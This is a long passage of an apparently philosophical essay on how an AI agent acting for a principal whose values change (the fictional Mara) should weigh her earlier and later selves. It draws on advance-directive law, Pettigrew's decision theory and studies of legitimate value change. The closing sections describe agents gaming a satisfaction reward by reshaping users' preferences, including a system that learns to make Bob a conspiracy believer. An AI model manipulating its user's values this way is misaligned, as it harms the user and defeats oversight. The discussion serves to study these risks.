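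If capacity is the threshold, the size of the change in values doesn't matter. Having a child may have changed more of what Mara cares about than early dementia changes in someone else, but she still has the final say. A man who can't follow a contract doesn't have the final say on it, even if his values have never changed. Some people will find this arbitrary. The usual justification is that capacity lets a person take over running her own life, and a convert or a new parent can do that as well as anyone.

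Capacity also depends on the decision. Two weeks after a difficult birth, Mara might be too exhausted to compare two countries' visa rules but still able to say that she wants to live near her mother. An agent should postpone the visa question if it can, and treat her wish about where to live as her own.

With a threshold like this, anyone who prefers the old instruction may be tempted to find that the principal lacks capacity, and a surprising change of mind can look like a symptom. The geriatrician in The Hague had said that she would have gone ahead even if her patient had told her not to, because dementia had made such statements meaningless. The first disciplinary board rejected that as a general assumption. An AI agent with 14 months of records of a career-minded Mara might similarly conclude that she isn't herself when she asks about nurseries. It would need evidence other than her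 new preference, such as her forgetting within minutes that there is an offer.

The medical arguments would apply to Mara if she lost capacity later. Suppose she moves home in month 15, is happy there for over a year, and has a severe stroke in month 30. In the philosophers' examples, the patient usually holds one set of values while competent and then declines, but Mara has held two. Dworkin's reasoning would favour the values she held just before the stroke, because those were the last she formed for herself. The usual order could give the wrong result here, because it puts a written directive first and the only document might be the one from month 1.

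The Dutch rule on timing handles this better. If Mara chose a nursery near her parents in month 16, while she was competent, the agent can treat that choice as a change to the old instruction, even though she never edited the file. A wish she expresses after the stroke wouldn't cancel the instruction by itself, but it could show that her situation isn't the one she planned for. The same approach suits a short illness. Vogelstein notes that patients who are unconscious or delirious usually still have their desires, so an agent that can't reach Mara in intensive care should work from what she wanted the week before.

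The Belgian worry also has a counterpart in Mara's case. If the earlier Mara expects her agent to drop the plan as soon as she wavers, she may tell it to sign something binding in month 2, before she can waver. That would be a real loss, because an early contract is likely to be a worse one. But Mara has a much weaker reason for haste than a woman facing dementia, who has to act early because she won't be able to decide later. Mara will still be able to decide, so she would be protecting her present preference against her own future judgement.

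### Proxies, purposes and revisions

Naming a proxy is the simplest of several medical practices that are also useful to a principal who never loses capacity. A proxy gives the agent somebody to ask when Mara can't answer and a deadline is close, and can notice things that never reach the agent's records. These are stronger reasons to have one than accuracy, since relatives predict patients' wishes only moderately well. Mara should choose carefully, because her mother would love her to be home and her co-author would love her to be abroad. She should also specify that the proxy has power only while she is out of reach.

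A proxy also needs some room for judgement. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, defends enforcing directives in general, but argues that when a directive is vague, the proxy may reassess the patient's life as a whole, including the person she has become. For Mara, this would mean that a friend interpreting an unclear instruction in month 14 may take the baby into account.

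Mara should also write down the reasons for her orders. The judges in The Hague could make sense of two conflicting clauses partly because they knew why the woman had written them. The Dutch code gives more weight to a statement in the patient's own words than to a printed form, and recommends that patients describe the circumstances they have in mind. An agent told only to "find me a post abroad" can't know whether Mara wants to go because the best laboratories are overseas or because she wants to live far from her family. If an excellent laboratory opens 20 minutes from her parents in month 10, a wish to work in the best laboratories would be a reason to apply there, but a wish for distance would count against it.

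Mara's stated purpose can't guide the agent once she no longer has it, but it does make the change easier to detect. The agent can ask, "You wanted some distance from your family. Is that still true?" She can answer that in a minute, whereas a general question about whether her values have changed might puzzle anyone.

Finally, Mara should return to her document. Dutch law sets no expiry date for a written request, but according to the code, doubts about it grow as it ages, and it carries more weight if the patient has updated it or confirmed it aloud. Mara could review hers every three months, before any step she can't undo, and after any event that might change her, such as a pregnancy. Each review lets her change the document to fit her current values, so it gradually stops protecting the values she held when she first wrote it, which is mostly an advantage for a competent principal.

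Revising a directive can also make things worse. The woman in The Hague updated hers, and the new wording caused much of the later trouble. Buijsen notes that no one knows why she added the words about choosing the time herself. The review committee thought she probably lost the capacity to decide about euthanasia during 2015, so in January of that year someone could still have read both versions back to her and asked what she meant.

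## Weighing the earlier and the later self together

When Mara can say what she wants, the agent should do it. But she leaves most of the choices in a long delegation to the agent, and she may say nothing for weeks at a time. In those weeks the agent could try to do reasonably well by both her earlier and her later self instead of picking one. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, works out in detail how a person could do this for herself. He had in mind his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he had struggled with for more than ten years, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued.

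### One person as a group of selves

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group. In a blog post about the book, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes the present self as holding the power to decide for the whole group until it steps down and the next self takes over. Each self gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The overall utility of an outcome is then a weighted sum:

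overall utility = (first self's weight × first self's utility) + (second self's weight × second self's utility) + …

The chooser combines these overall utilities with probabilities in the usual way and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The probabilities come only from the present self, while the utilities come from every self. Pettigrew explains the difference by imagining someone who decides for a group. If the members disagree only about the facts, she can listen to everyone's estimates, revise her own and act on the revised estimate. That is fair to everyone, because they all wanted to get the facts right. But if their values differ and she acts only on her own, the others have grounds to complain.

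Pettigrew also favors averaging over other kinds of compromise, because he thinks a compromise should lie no further than it must from what each self thinks. The earlier Mara scores the overseas contract at 90 and the house near her family at 30, while the later Mara scores them at 20 and 80. Suppose someone proposes scoring both at 70. On a graph with one option on each axis, scores of about 58 and 53 are closer to both Maras' scores than that proposal is. Those scores are a weighted average, with about 54% of the weight on the earlier self. Pettigrew argues that for every compromise except a weighted average, some alternative is closer to all the selves at once. The argument depends on measuring disagreement as straight-line distance, which he defends with five further conditions.

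### The theories Pettigrew rejects

One theory holds that the earlier and later selves don't really disagree, so there is no need to weigh them against each other. Suppose a friend offers on Monday to deliver ice cream on Friday. You like lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate later, so you should ask for chocolate. Your values haven't changed, because you want the pleasure of eating on both days and only the flavor that gives it differs. Pettigrew accepts this account of ice cream. To cover careers as well, the theory needs something that people value all their lives, and the best candidate he can find is getting whatever they prefer at the time.

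That candidate gives odd results. Chinara, one of Pettigrew's characters, badly wants to have written a novel, but she expects to stop caring about it once it is finished. She would never have what she wants while she wants it, so on this theory she shouldn't start, although starting seems perfectly rational. Another character, Aneri, can work in conservation, which suits her fairly well, or join the police, which would change her values until police work suited her very slightly better than conservation does now. On this theory she must join the police. Pettigrew objects that this ignores what she values now.

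People also have higher preferences, which are preferences about their preferences. Giang takes everything seriously and would like to enjoy frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a more light-hearted friend. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to a general rule that people choose by the values they would most like to have. This works for Giang, but higher preferences can change too. In month 1 Mara may have wanted to be someone who puts science first, and in month 14 she may want to be someone who puts her child first. It is also unclear why the higher preference should take priority. A man who loves reality television and wishes he loved Handel could try to develop a taste for Handel, or he could decide that the wish was snobbery and drop it.

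The third theory holds that each outcome has one true utility and that people's values are their estimates of it. Mara's change would then be a change of belief, and her later self might be better informed. But she still couldn't always defer to what she expects to believe later. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew mainly objects that the theory requires far too many facts about value. Most people agree that the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but few believe there is a correct figure for how much better particle physics is than playing in a band, or how much better it is to have a good laboratory than a grandmother downstairs.

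### Mara's options at every weight

Let *w* be the weight on the earlier Mara, which leaves 1 − *w* for the later one. The overseas contract (A) then scores 90*w* + 20(1 − *w*), or 20 + 70*w*. The other three options are scored the same way.

| Option | Overall utility | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overseas contract | 20 + 70*w* | 20 | 37.5 | 55 | 72.5 | 90 |
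| B: home near her family | 80 − 50*w* | 80 | 67.5 | 55 | 42.5 | 30 |
| C: keep both open | 65 + 5*w* | 65 | 66.25 | 67.5 | 68.75 | 70 |
| D: let both lapse | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At equal weights, A and B tie and C beats both. C is the best option for any *w* between about 0.27 and 0.69, so an agent should pay for the three months even if it can't tell whether the earlier self deserves 30% of the weight or 60%.

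This depends on C being a good compromise. If the fees were so high that both selves scored C at 50, C would never be the best option, because either A or B scores at least 55 at every weight. Once the three months are up, the choice between A and B depends on whether *w* is above or below a half. At *w* = 0.51, A leads by only 55.7 to 54.5, but the choice still changes each self's score by 60 points.

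Before the birth, the calculation also needs probabilities. Suppose Mara is newly pregnant in month 6, has to choose between A (the contract) and B (the house) at once, and thinks there is a 70% chance that motherhood will change her values as in the table. If it does, weighting her earlier and later scores equally gives both options 55. If it doesn't, her later scores match her earlier ones, so A scores 90 and B scores 30. A's expected score is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 90 = 65.5 and B's is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 30 = 47.5, so A's lead comes entirely from the 30% chance that her values stay the same.

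The result can also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be introverted or extroverted. As he learns more about her, he comes to prefer whichever he thinks is more likely. For example, he might give 6 to the kind of child he thinks 75% likely and −10 to the other, for an expected score of 2. He rates being Sophie's parent at 2 at every stage and not adopting at 1, so adopting wins. But if he lists "introvert" and "extrovert" as separate outcomes and averages his selves' scores for each, adopting scores 0 and loses, because some of his selves will have given −10 to the kind of child she really is.

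His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves will ever care about. This is hard to do before a transformative experience. In month 1, Mara's agent might list rents, salaries and laboratories but leave out how far each home is from a children's hospital, because nothing in her records suggests she will ever care about that.

### What a point is worth to each self

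All these sums depend on a point meaning the same amount to both Maras. Decision theorists measure utility by the risks a person would accept. The later Mara likes the house best and the contract least. If she would be equally happy with C for certain or a 75% chance of the house and a 25% chance of the contract, then C lies three-quarters of the way up her scale. That gives C a score of 65 on a scale from 20 to 80, or 195 on a scale from 60 to 240. Both scales describe her preferences equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

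The second set multiplies all her scores by three. With equal weights, A scores 75, B 135, C 132.5 and D 80. B, the house, has overtaken C, though Mara's preferences haven't changed. Tripling one self's scores affects the ranking in the same way as tripling its weight. Here it cuts the earlier self's effective weight from 0.5 to 0.25, just below the 0.27 at which C stops winning. A weight of 0.5 therefore has no definite meaning until somebody has fixed the two scales. Economists have long faced this problem when comparing different people, and R. A. Briggs raised it in 2015 for the selves of one person.

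The zero point can also matter when a choice determines which later self will exist. It doesn't matter in Mara's case, because adding 40 to every score the later Mara gives would raise all four options equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Pettigrew scores Aneri's police career at 3 by her present values and at 10 by the values she would acquire, and he scores conservation work at 5 throughout. If her past self has no weight, she should join the police whenever her present self has less than five-sevenths (about 71%) of the total weight. Subtracting 4 from every score the future police officer gives would leave that self's preferences unchanged but lower the threshold to a third.

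Pettigrew considers several ways to line up the scales, including a rule that sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. He objects that a man could then raise the score of everything else in his life by imagining worse and worse outcomes. The rule would be particularly unfair to a new parent. The later Mara can imagine losing her child, which is far worse than anything on her earlier scale. If that loss were set at 0, the difference between her scores for the two homes would shrink, and she would have less say over where she lives.

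He adapts another idea from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty, which is to match the scales using something whose value has stayed the same, such as a bowl of chocolate ice cream. But utilities apply to whole outcomes, and every outcome in which Mara eats ice cream also includes where she lives, which she now values differently.

In Pettigrew's own solution, "matching intervals", Mara compares differences instead. Suppose the later Mara judges that the house has gained as much value for her as the earlier gap between the contract and letting both offers lapse. On the earlier scale that gap was 90 − 40 = 50, so the house has risen from 30 to 80. She also judges that the contract has lost as much as the earlier gap between it and going back to her old office job, which her earlier self scored at 20. That gap was 70, so the contract has fallen from 90 to 20. These two judgements fix both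 the zero and the size of a point on her later scale, so nobody can triple her scores as long as she sticks to them. The gamble then puts C at 65.

Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons, since they don't have to sense the absolute strength of a desire. But only the later Mara will have experienced both sets of values, so the comparisons all come from one of the two interested parties. Her memory may also mislead her, as it may have misled the former colostomy patients. The agent can't get these judgements from her before the birth or while she is in intensive care.

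The agent can work out without her how large an error would matter. With equal weights, C stays ahead as long as one of the later Mara's points is worth between about 0.44 and 2.67 of the earlier Mara's. That range includes doubling but not tripling. If the agent has no reason to think that the later Mara cares more than twice or less than half as strongly as the earlier one did, it can pay for C with some confidence.

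### Selves as strangers

In her 2022 review of the book, Paul objected that this method treats a person's own future selves as strangers. A minister planning a railway adds up the interests of other people, whereas Mara in month 6 will herself become the mother whose scores she is averaging. The objection is serious for people deciding about their own lives, especially if they agree with Paul that such decisions should come from the chooser's own point of view.

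A delegate, however, really is a third party. The agent won't become the earlier or the later Mara, so it gives up no inside view by adding up their scores. Similarly, a trustee who manages a fund for a widow during her life and for her children afterwards has to balance income now against growth later, although he will receive neither. Paul's objection is therefore much weaker when an agent does the weighing.

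Part of it still holds, because the two Maras are less separate than the trustee's beneficiaries. The children can insist on their share of the fund whatever the widow says, but the earlier Mara can't insist on the plan, because the later Mara can release the agent from it.

### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves the weights we give to different selves almost entirely open, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one, for instance by sharing more of its memories and values (Burri 2022, *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*). This keeps people from dropping their values as soon as some other set would be easier to satisfy. He gives past selves weight if the present self is benefiting from sacrifices they made.

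The earlier Mara spent her savings on a foreign qualification. If it now helps her get a job near her parents, then on this view she owes her earlier self something, and she might set *w* at 0.2. The house would then score 70 and C 66. But in month 1 the earlier Mara was the present self and the mother was a distant possibility, so she might have set *w* at 0.75, which makes the contract best. Neither has made a mistake, because closeness depends on who is choosing. The agent isn't one of Mara's selves, so it can't find the right weight by asking which self is closer.

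Discounting distant selves can also waste money. Pettigrew discusses Arif Ahmed's objection that people who discount their future in this way are open to exploitation. Suppose Mara gives next year's self 50% of the weight of her present self, and the self of the year after 40%. A benefit worth 100 next year then counts for 50 now, and one worth 150 a year later counts for 60, so she pays a small fee to swap the first for the second. A year later, the first benefit would be immediate and count for 100, while the second would still be a year away and count for 75, so she pays another fee to swap back and ends up with the benefit she started with, less two fees.

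Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation doesn't make someone irrational. He may be right about people, who can hardly avoid judging the future from their present point of view. But an agent can avoid this, and it would be doing its job badly if it kept paying cancellation fees out of Mara's account. Once she has told it how much weight to give her earlier and later selves, it should keep to that weighting until she changes it.

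Burri doubts that Pettigrew's theory offers much practical guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to make the promise now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make it, since his present self is closer to him than his retired self. Burri adds Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory also allows that reason, so it can support either choice.

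Burri's suggestion works better for a person judging her own values than for a delegate. An agent that gave extra weight to whichever version of Mara it thought morally better would be running her life by its own view of ambition and family. Nobody reading its recommendation would notice, because the judgement would appear only as a slightly higher or lower *w*.

Mara should set the weights, and she can change them as long as she is competent. If she wrote in month 1 that *w* must stay at 1 for good, she would only be repeating her order to ignore her later wishes, and this would bind her no more than the original order did. A friend might fairly tell her in month 14 that she is giving too little weight to what she once gave up. The agent may tell her this too, but it must still carry out her decision.

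She can say how much weight her earlier self should get without giving a number. Before the birth, the agent could ask, "If I can't reach you for a few weeks, how far should I keep following the old plan?" She might answer, "Only where stopping would waste money we've already spent." That gives the earlier self some weight in a few decisions and none in the rest, which is probably closer to what she means than any single figure. Many principals will never answer such a question. If a company builds equal weights into its agents, it has chosen for those principals, so it should tell them so and let them change the weights.

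## Which changes of value a delegate should follow

As long as Mara is competent, she can withdraw her old instructions and reset the weights. This gives great power to her current values, which somebody else may have instilled. Suppose that in month 14 she wants to give her savings to a group she met four months ago, whose members have talked her out of seeing her friends. She understands what she is doing and is sure she wants it, but most people would still hope her agent didn't simply send the money.

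A change of values is legitimate if the way it happened gives a delegate reason to follow the new values. Whether the new values are good is not part of the definition.

### What better information can't settle

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways in which people's preferences change. People learn facts and discover what they enjoy. They reflect, and see more clearly what follows from what they already care about. They may also change their preferences deliberately, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. Or they may drift without deciding anything, or go through a transformation.

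When values change through learning or reflection, the designer of an AI agent can have it follow the user's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and thought harder. If the agent finds out that the director of the overseas laboratory bullies his staff, turning down the post serves both her earlier and later self.

However, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, preferences that result from drift, volition or transformation are no better informed than the old ones. No fact about salaries or nurseries would have given Mara in month 1 the preferences she had as a mother in month 14. To be fully informed, she might also need to know what motherhood is like. If Paul is right, she could learn that only by becoming a mother, which would probably change her values. Her "informed" preferences would then just be her later self's preferences.

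Serving whatever the person wants at the moment is unsafe, because an AI system with that goal may find it easier to change her preferences than to satisfy them. A delegate therefore needs some way to judge which changes in her values to follow.

### Four tests on four changes

A delegate could ask whether the earlier self would have approved of the change, whether the later self approves, whether the change came about without deception or pressure, or whether it was a response to reasons. The table applies each question to Mara's parenthood and to three other changes. For religious conversion, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Saul, who became the apostle Paul after an experience on the road to Damascus. The last row is about someone who has become content with a life that others forced on her.

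| Change | Earlier self would approve? | Later self approves? | Free of deception and pressure? | Responded to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | Often not | Usually | Usually | Partly |
| Religious conversion | Often not | Yes | Depends on the community | Disputed |
| Recruitment into a cult | No | Yes, while it lasts | No | Hardly |
| Contentment after oppression | No | Yes | No, though perhaps nobody lied | Partly |

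The two approval columns hardly vary from row to row, so neither can tell a new parent from a cult recruit.

Requiring the earlier self's approval would rule out much real growth. Imagine a man whose family raised him to despise immigrants. After working beside some for three years, he loses his contempt, a change that would have disgusted him at the start. A delegate that required his earlier self's approval would keep declining his new friends' invitations. The rule would also give the most protection to his strongest prejudices, because those are the ones he would least have approved of losing.

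In a gentler version of the test, the earlier self judges ways of changing rather than results. In month 1 Mara might dread giving up science and still accept that whatever she came to feel for a child would be her own. She could write, "Trust changes I make among people I'm free to leave, and be careful if I've stopped seeing my friends." That would help an agent a good deal, but it can't be the whole test, because Saul would hardly have agreed in advance to a change that involved going blind on the road.

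A delegate should not follow a change of values just because the later self approves of it, since successful manipulation also produces approval. If approval were enough, a cult that left its members with no doubts would pass the test more easily than a less effective one that left them with some.

Some evidence of this problem comes from ordinary AI use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. Ratings also stayed high where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. They fell below the usual level where the distortion had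 reached users' value judgements, and some people who had sent messages written by the assistant regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A delegate should therefore treat approval as some evidence, especially if it lasts, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

Asking about deception and pressure does identify the cult, but it is hard to decide how much pressure is too much. A newborn puts more pressure on its parents than most preachers put on a congregation, and Mara's mother may ring every Sunday to ask when she is coming home. Someone could also change Mara's values a great deal without lying, by carefully choosing which true things to tell her.

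The remaining test is whether the change responded to reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a person who reconsiders what is important, in a way she would endorse on further reflection, with one whose values drift under outside pressure or manipulation. One sign of the difference is whether the person would still give up the new value if she found good reason to. For example, a religious convert who would leave if the founder turned out to have forged the scriptures is responding to reasons, while one who would explain away any such discovery probably isn't.

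Parenthood fits this test awkwardly. No one argues Mara into loving her child, but once she does, the child's needs are clearly reasons for her. In religion, people disagree about what counts as a reason. A believer may think Saul had the best possible reason to convert, while a sceptic may think a seizure caused his conversion. An agent that had to choose between these views would be deciding a theological question.

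An agent may not see the reasons for a person's choices anyway. Edelman and colleagues note that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons, and people changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. Some people also weighed fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they found that they couldn't tell the two apart from choices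 alone.

Since no test is reliable by itself, a delegate should presume that a competent principal's change of values is legitimate unless it has evidence that something like lies, isolation or threats caused the change. The size of the change doesn't count as such evidence. When the delegate does find evidence, the best response is often to tell the principal. If Mara's adviser earns commission on inland flats, the delegate can tell her so. If she still wants the flat a week after hearing this, the deception probably no longer explains why she wants it.

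A cult recruit may disregard the same sort of warning, and she is still a competent adult who can dismiss her agent. Evidence of manipulation gives the agent grounds to delay a large transfer, and perhaps to refuse it. It doesn't let Mara's wishes from month 1 override her current ones, and it has no bearing on wishes the group didn't influence, such as a change of dentist.

### Adaptive preferences

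Contentment after oppression is hard to judge because it may arise without anyone manipulating or lying to the person. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person comes to want what is available because better things were unavailable, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues connect the idea with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who used it to argue that satisfied preferences don't prove that someone is well off.

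Ines, also fictional, wanted to be an engineer at 18, but nobody in her town would let a woman study. At 40 she keeps the accounts of the family shop and likes it. Suppose staying at the shop scores 75 by her present values and starting an engineering degree now would score 35. If she had been free to study at 18, she would have become an engineer, with an engineer's values, and her life would have scored 90 by those values.

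The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that a preference like Ines's can be both bad and good for the person who has it, depending on when one asks. At 18, Ines had a better path open to her in principle, so it was bad for her to become someone who wanted the shop. At 40 she is that person, and keeping the shop is better for her than a degree she no longer wants. Comparing 90 with 75 is valid only if a point means the same on both scales, which is hard to establish, but comparing 75 with 35 doesn't depend on this.

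A delegate therefore has to judge forming such a preference separately from satisfying it. An agent working for Ines at 18 should not have helped to make her content by hiding the colleges that would take her. An agent working for her at 40 should help her run the shop, and ignoring her wishes because of where they came from would be insulting. It might also mention, once, that a nearby college now runs evening courses. If she declines a course she could take, there is less reason to think that she wants the shop only because she had no choice.

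Not every adaptation is suspect. Dialysis patients who come to value quieter pleasures are also adjusting to a more limited life, but nobody imposed those limits for their own advantage. This distinction is useful, though it is harder to draw when a bad employer or a poor health service makes an illness worse.

### Self-determination and limits on influence

In her workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. An agent that keeps sending Mara overseas vacancies and dismisses her questions about nurseries as irrelevant prevents a legitimate change in her values, even if it carefully avoids manipulating her.

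Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from politics, where people can call an election fair whoever wins it. Her main criterion for a legitimate change of values is self-determination, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the change while it is happening. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same taste, only the process can explain why Elsa's case is troubling. Finley falls for jazz after an algorithm keeps recommending videos of it, and Ammann thinks that case has features of both.

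Ammann presents this as a starting point and leaves cases such as parenting and education for later work. Becoming a parent is also a problem for it. Mara may have chosen freely to have a child, but she can't turn back partway, and Saul had even less control. If being able to turn back were essential, some of the changes people value most wouldn't qualify. It seems better to treat the loss of control as a warning sign when someone else has engineered it, as Elsa's cult does with drugs and coercion.

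Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, concentrate on what an AI system may do to its user. They propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values, for example by finding her extra work to support a family she then never sees.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back with the preferences she has at the end, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
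- **Bounded influence.** The system should not move her preferences too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement is still approval by the later self, so by itself it would excuse a thorough manipulator. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. Suppose Mara's desire to live near family is scored from 0 to 100, and would rise from 30 to 80 over 14 months with an agent that only answered questions. With her actual agent, which often forwards her mother's photographs, it reaches 86. The 50-point rise is her own, and only the 6-point gap counts against the agent. Kanwal and Tran cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the monthly gaps over the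 whole period, so a 6-point gap that lasted seven months would use up 42 points of the agent's allowance.

This has the attractive result that the size of a change doesn't by itself determine whether it is acceptable. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, how large the caps should be and what the baseline is. If the baseline were a good human careers adviser who would have brought Mara to 84, her agent's gap would shrink to 2. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly where a person's existing path contains discrimination, addiction or violence. An agent that told the young Ines about a distant college might shift her preferences a great deal, which would count against it under a strict cap.

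### When the delegate causes the change

*Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi 2022) asks when someone may try to stop another person from choosing a transformative experience. Akhlaghi objects to allowing interference when the experience would be bad for the chooser, because often nobody can know this beforehand, and because even with full knowledge it would be unclear whether the present or the future person's interests should decide.

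He argues instead that people have a right to find out for themselves who they will become, because making such choices is part of shaping their own lives. The right belongs to the person facing the choice now, so nobody has to speak for her future self. Everyone else has a duty not to interfere, and this duty is stronger the more the choice is likely to change her. Stopping a friend from going to university therefore needs a far better justification than stopping him from trying his first cheeseburger. Other moral reasons can outweigh the duty, for example when someone wants to find out what a killing spree is like.

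The duty covers force, coercion and manipulation. It sometimes covers even honest argument, as when someone argues too early or too forcefully, or talks as though he knows what the experience would be like for the other person. Suppose Mara is deciding in month 2 whether to try for a child, and on the morning she means to settle it the agent sends her six studies of mothers' publication records. The agent may have wronged her even if all six are sound. It would be different if she had asked for them. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, giving factual information on request is acceptable.

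This seems too strict for a delegate with a job to do. If a fellowship ends automatically after six months' leave, an agent managing Mara's career should tell her this even if she doesn't ask. It has no such reason to offer an unrequested opinion on whether motherhood would suit her.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, deny that any special right exists. They argue that it can't hold for many transformative choices and would protect many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. But they agree with Akhlaghi that interference is justified less often than people suppose. An agent needs only this last point, and also owes Mara a duty of loyalty that her friends don't.

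Akhlaghi discusses only attempts to prevent a change. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues for a matching right not to undergo one, based on the same value of self-authorship. One of his examples is a person who takes a job in a very different culture and expects their spouse to come too. He also describes a kind of compulsion in which one person arranges things so that another has to choose a certain way, as a walker does by stepping firmly to one side of a path. By month 14 Mara's agent may have done something similar by giving up her tenancy and turning down the post in her home town. It can answer that she asked for a career abroad, but that answer would fail if it had closed off her home town to stop her from becoming attached to it.

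In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents said they didn't want a system that influences users' opinions, a category that included bias. No other trait drew objections from more than 5%. But an agent that finds Mara's jobs, arranges her introductions and summarises her news can't avoid influencing her. If it reads 300 vacancies a month and forwards ten, she will imagine her future mostly from those ten. If it forwards none, she may never learn of some lives she could have had. The right Akhlaghi describes protects the choices a person faces, but it doesn't determine which options the agent should show her.

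The duty can rule out selecting options in order to control who Mara becomes. Suppose a field hospital invites her to spend a year running its laboratory, and the agent knows that people who do this often give up research afterwards. The agent may leave the invitation out because the pay is below the minimum she set, but not to protect the ambition she had in month 1. It also must not push the invitation because a more contented Mara would be easier to serve. The list she receives looks the same whatever the reason for an omission, so the agent should record why it dropped each option and let her look through these records. If she has asked for help in changing, perhaps by meeting people who are settled abroad, the agent can choose introductions for that purpose because she chose it herself.

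The agent can book Mara a long trial stay either overseas or near her family. It has no neutral option, because if it books neither, her present surroundings will shape her instead. It should let her decide which influence to accept by describing both stays, warning her that she may well want to remain wherever she goes, and booking the one she picks.

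## What an AI agent is rewarded for when preferences change

Whether Mara's agent would describe both trial stays and let her pick one depends largely on how its developer trained it. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually does more of whatever earned the most. If the reward is Mara's satisfaction at the end of the five years, the agent can earn the same reward by finding her a better life or by making her easier to satisfy.

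### Rewards that depend on a state of mind

The usual mathematical model for this kind of training is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, such as Mara having two applications out and £6,000 in savings. The agent takes an action, such as paying for a language course. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns the step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

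In this model the reward function never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the user might be in. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the user would judge the agent's actions, such as values, beliefs and moods. The transition function now covers the mind as well as the world, so an action can change both. The same step can also have several scores. Turning down a conference might lose 20 points by the earlier Mara's values and gain 5 by the later Mara's, and the new model has no rule for which figure the agent should add to its total.

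Sometimes this makes no difference, because one policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when there is no such policy. Mara's decision in month 14 is normatively ambiguous, since the contract is best by one set of values and the house by the other. The reward functions to consider include those the user would have only as a result of the agent's actions.

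A designer can write a single reward function that treats the user's state of mind as one more fact about the world, but may still have to choose whose values count. The natural approach, scoring each step by the values the user has at that step, already makes that choice, and it can go badly wrong.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially dislikes them, and values each step in which he is shown one at −100 and each step without one at 10. But a single showing makes him a believer, and he then values each further showing at 100 and each step without one at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old views.

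Suppose training scores each step by Bob's values at that step. The first showing gets a reward of −100 because he still dislikes it, and every later one gets +100.

| Steps in the horizon | Total if the system always shows them | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone. If it plans any further ahead, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Those ten showings would score −1,000 by his original values.

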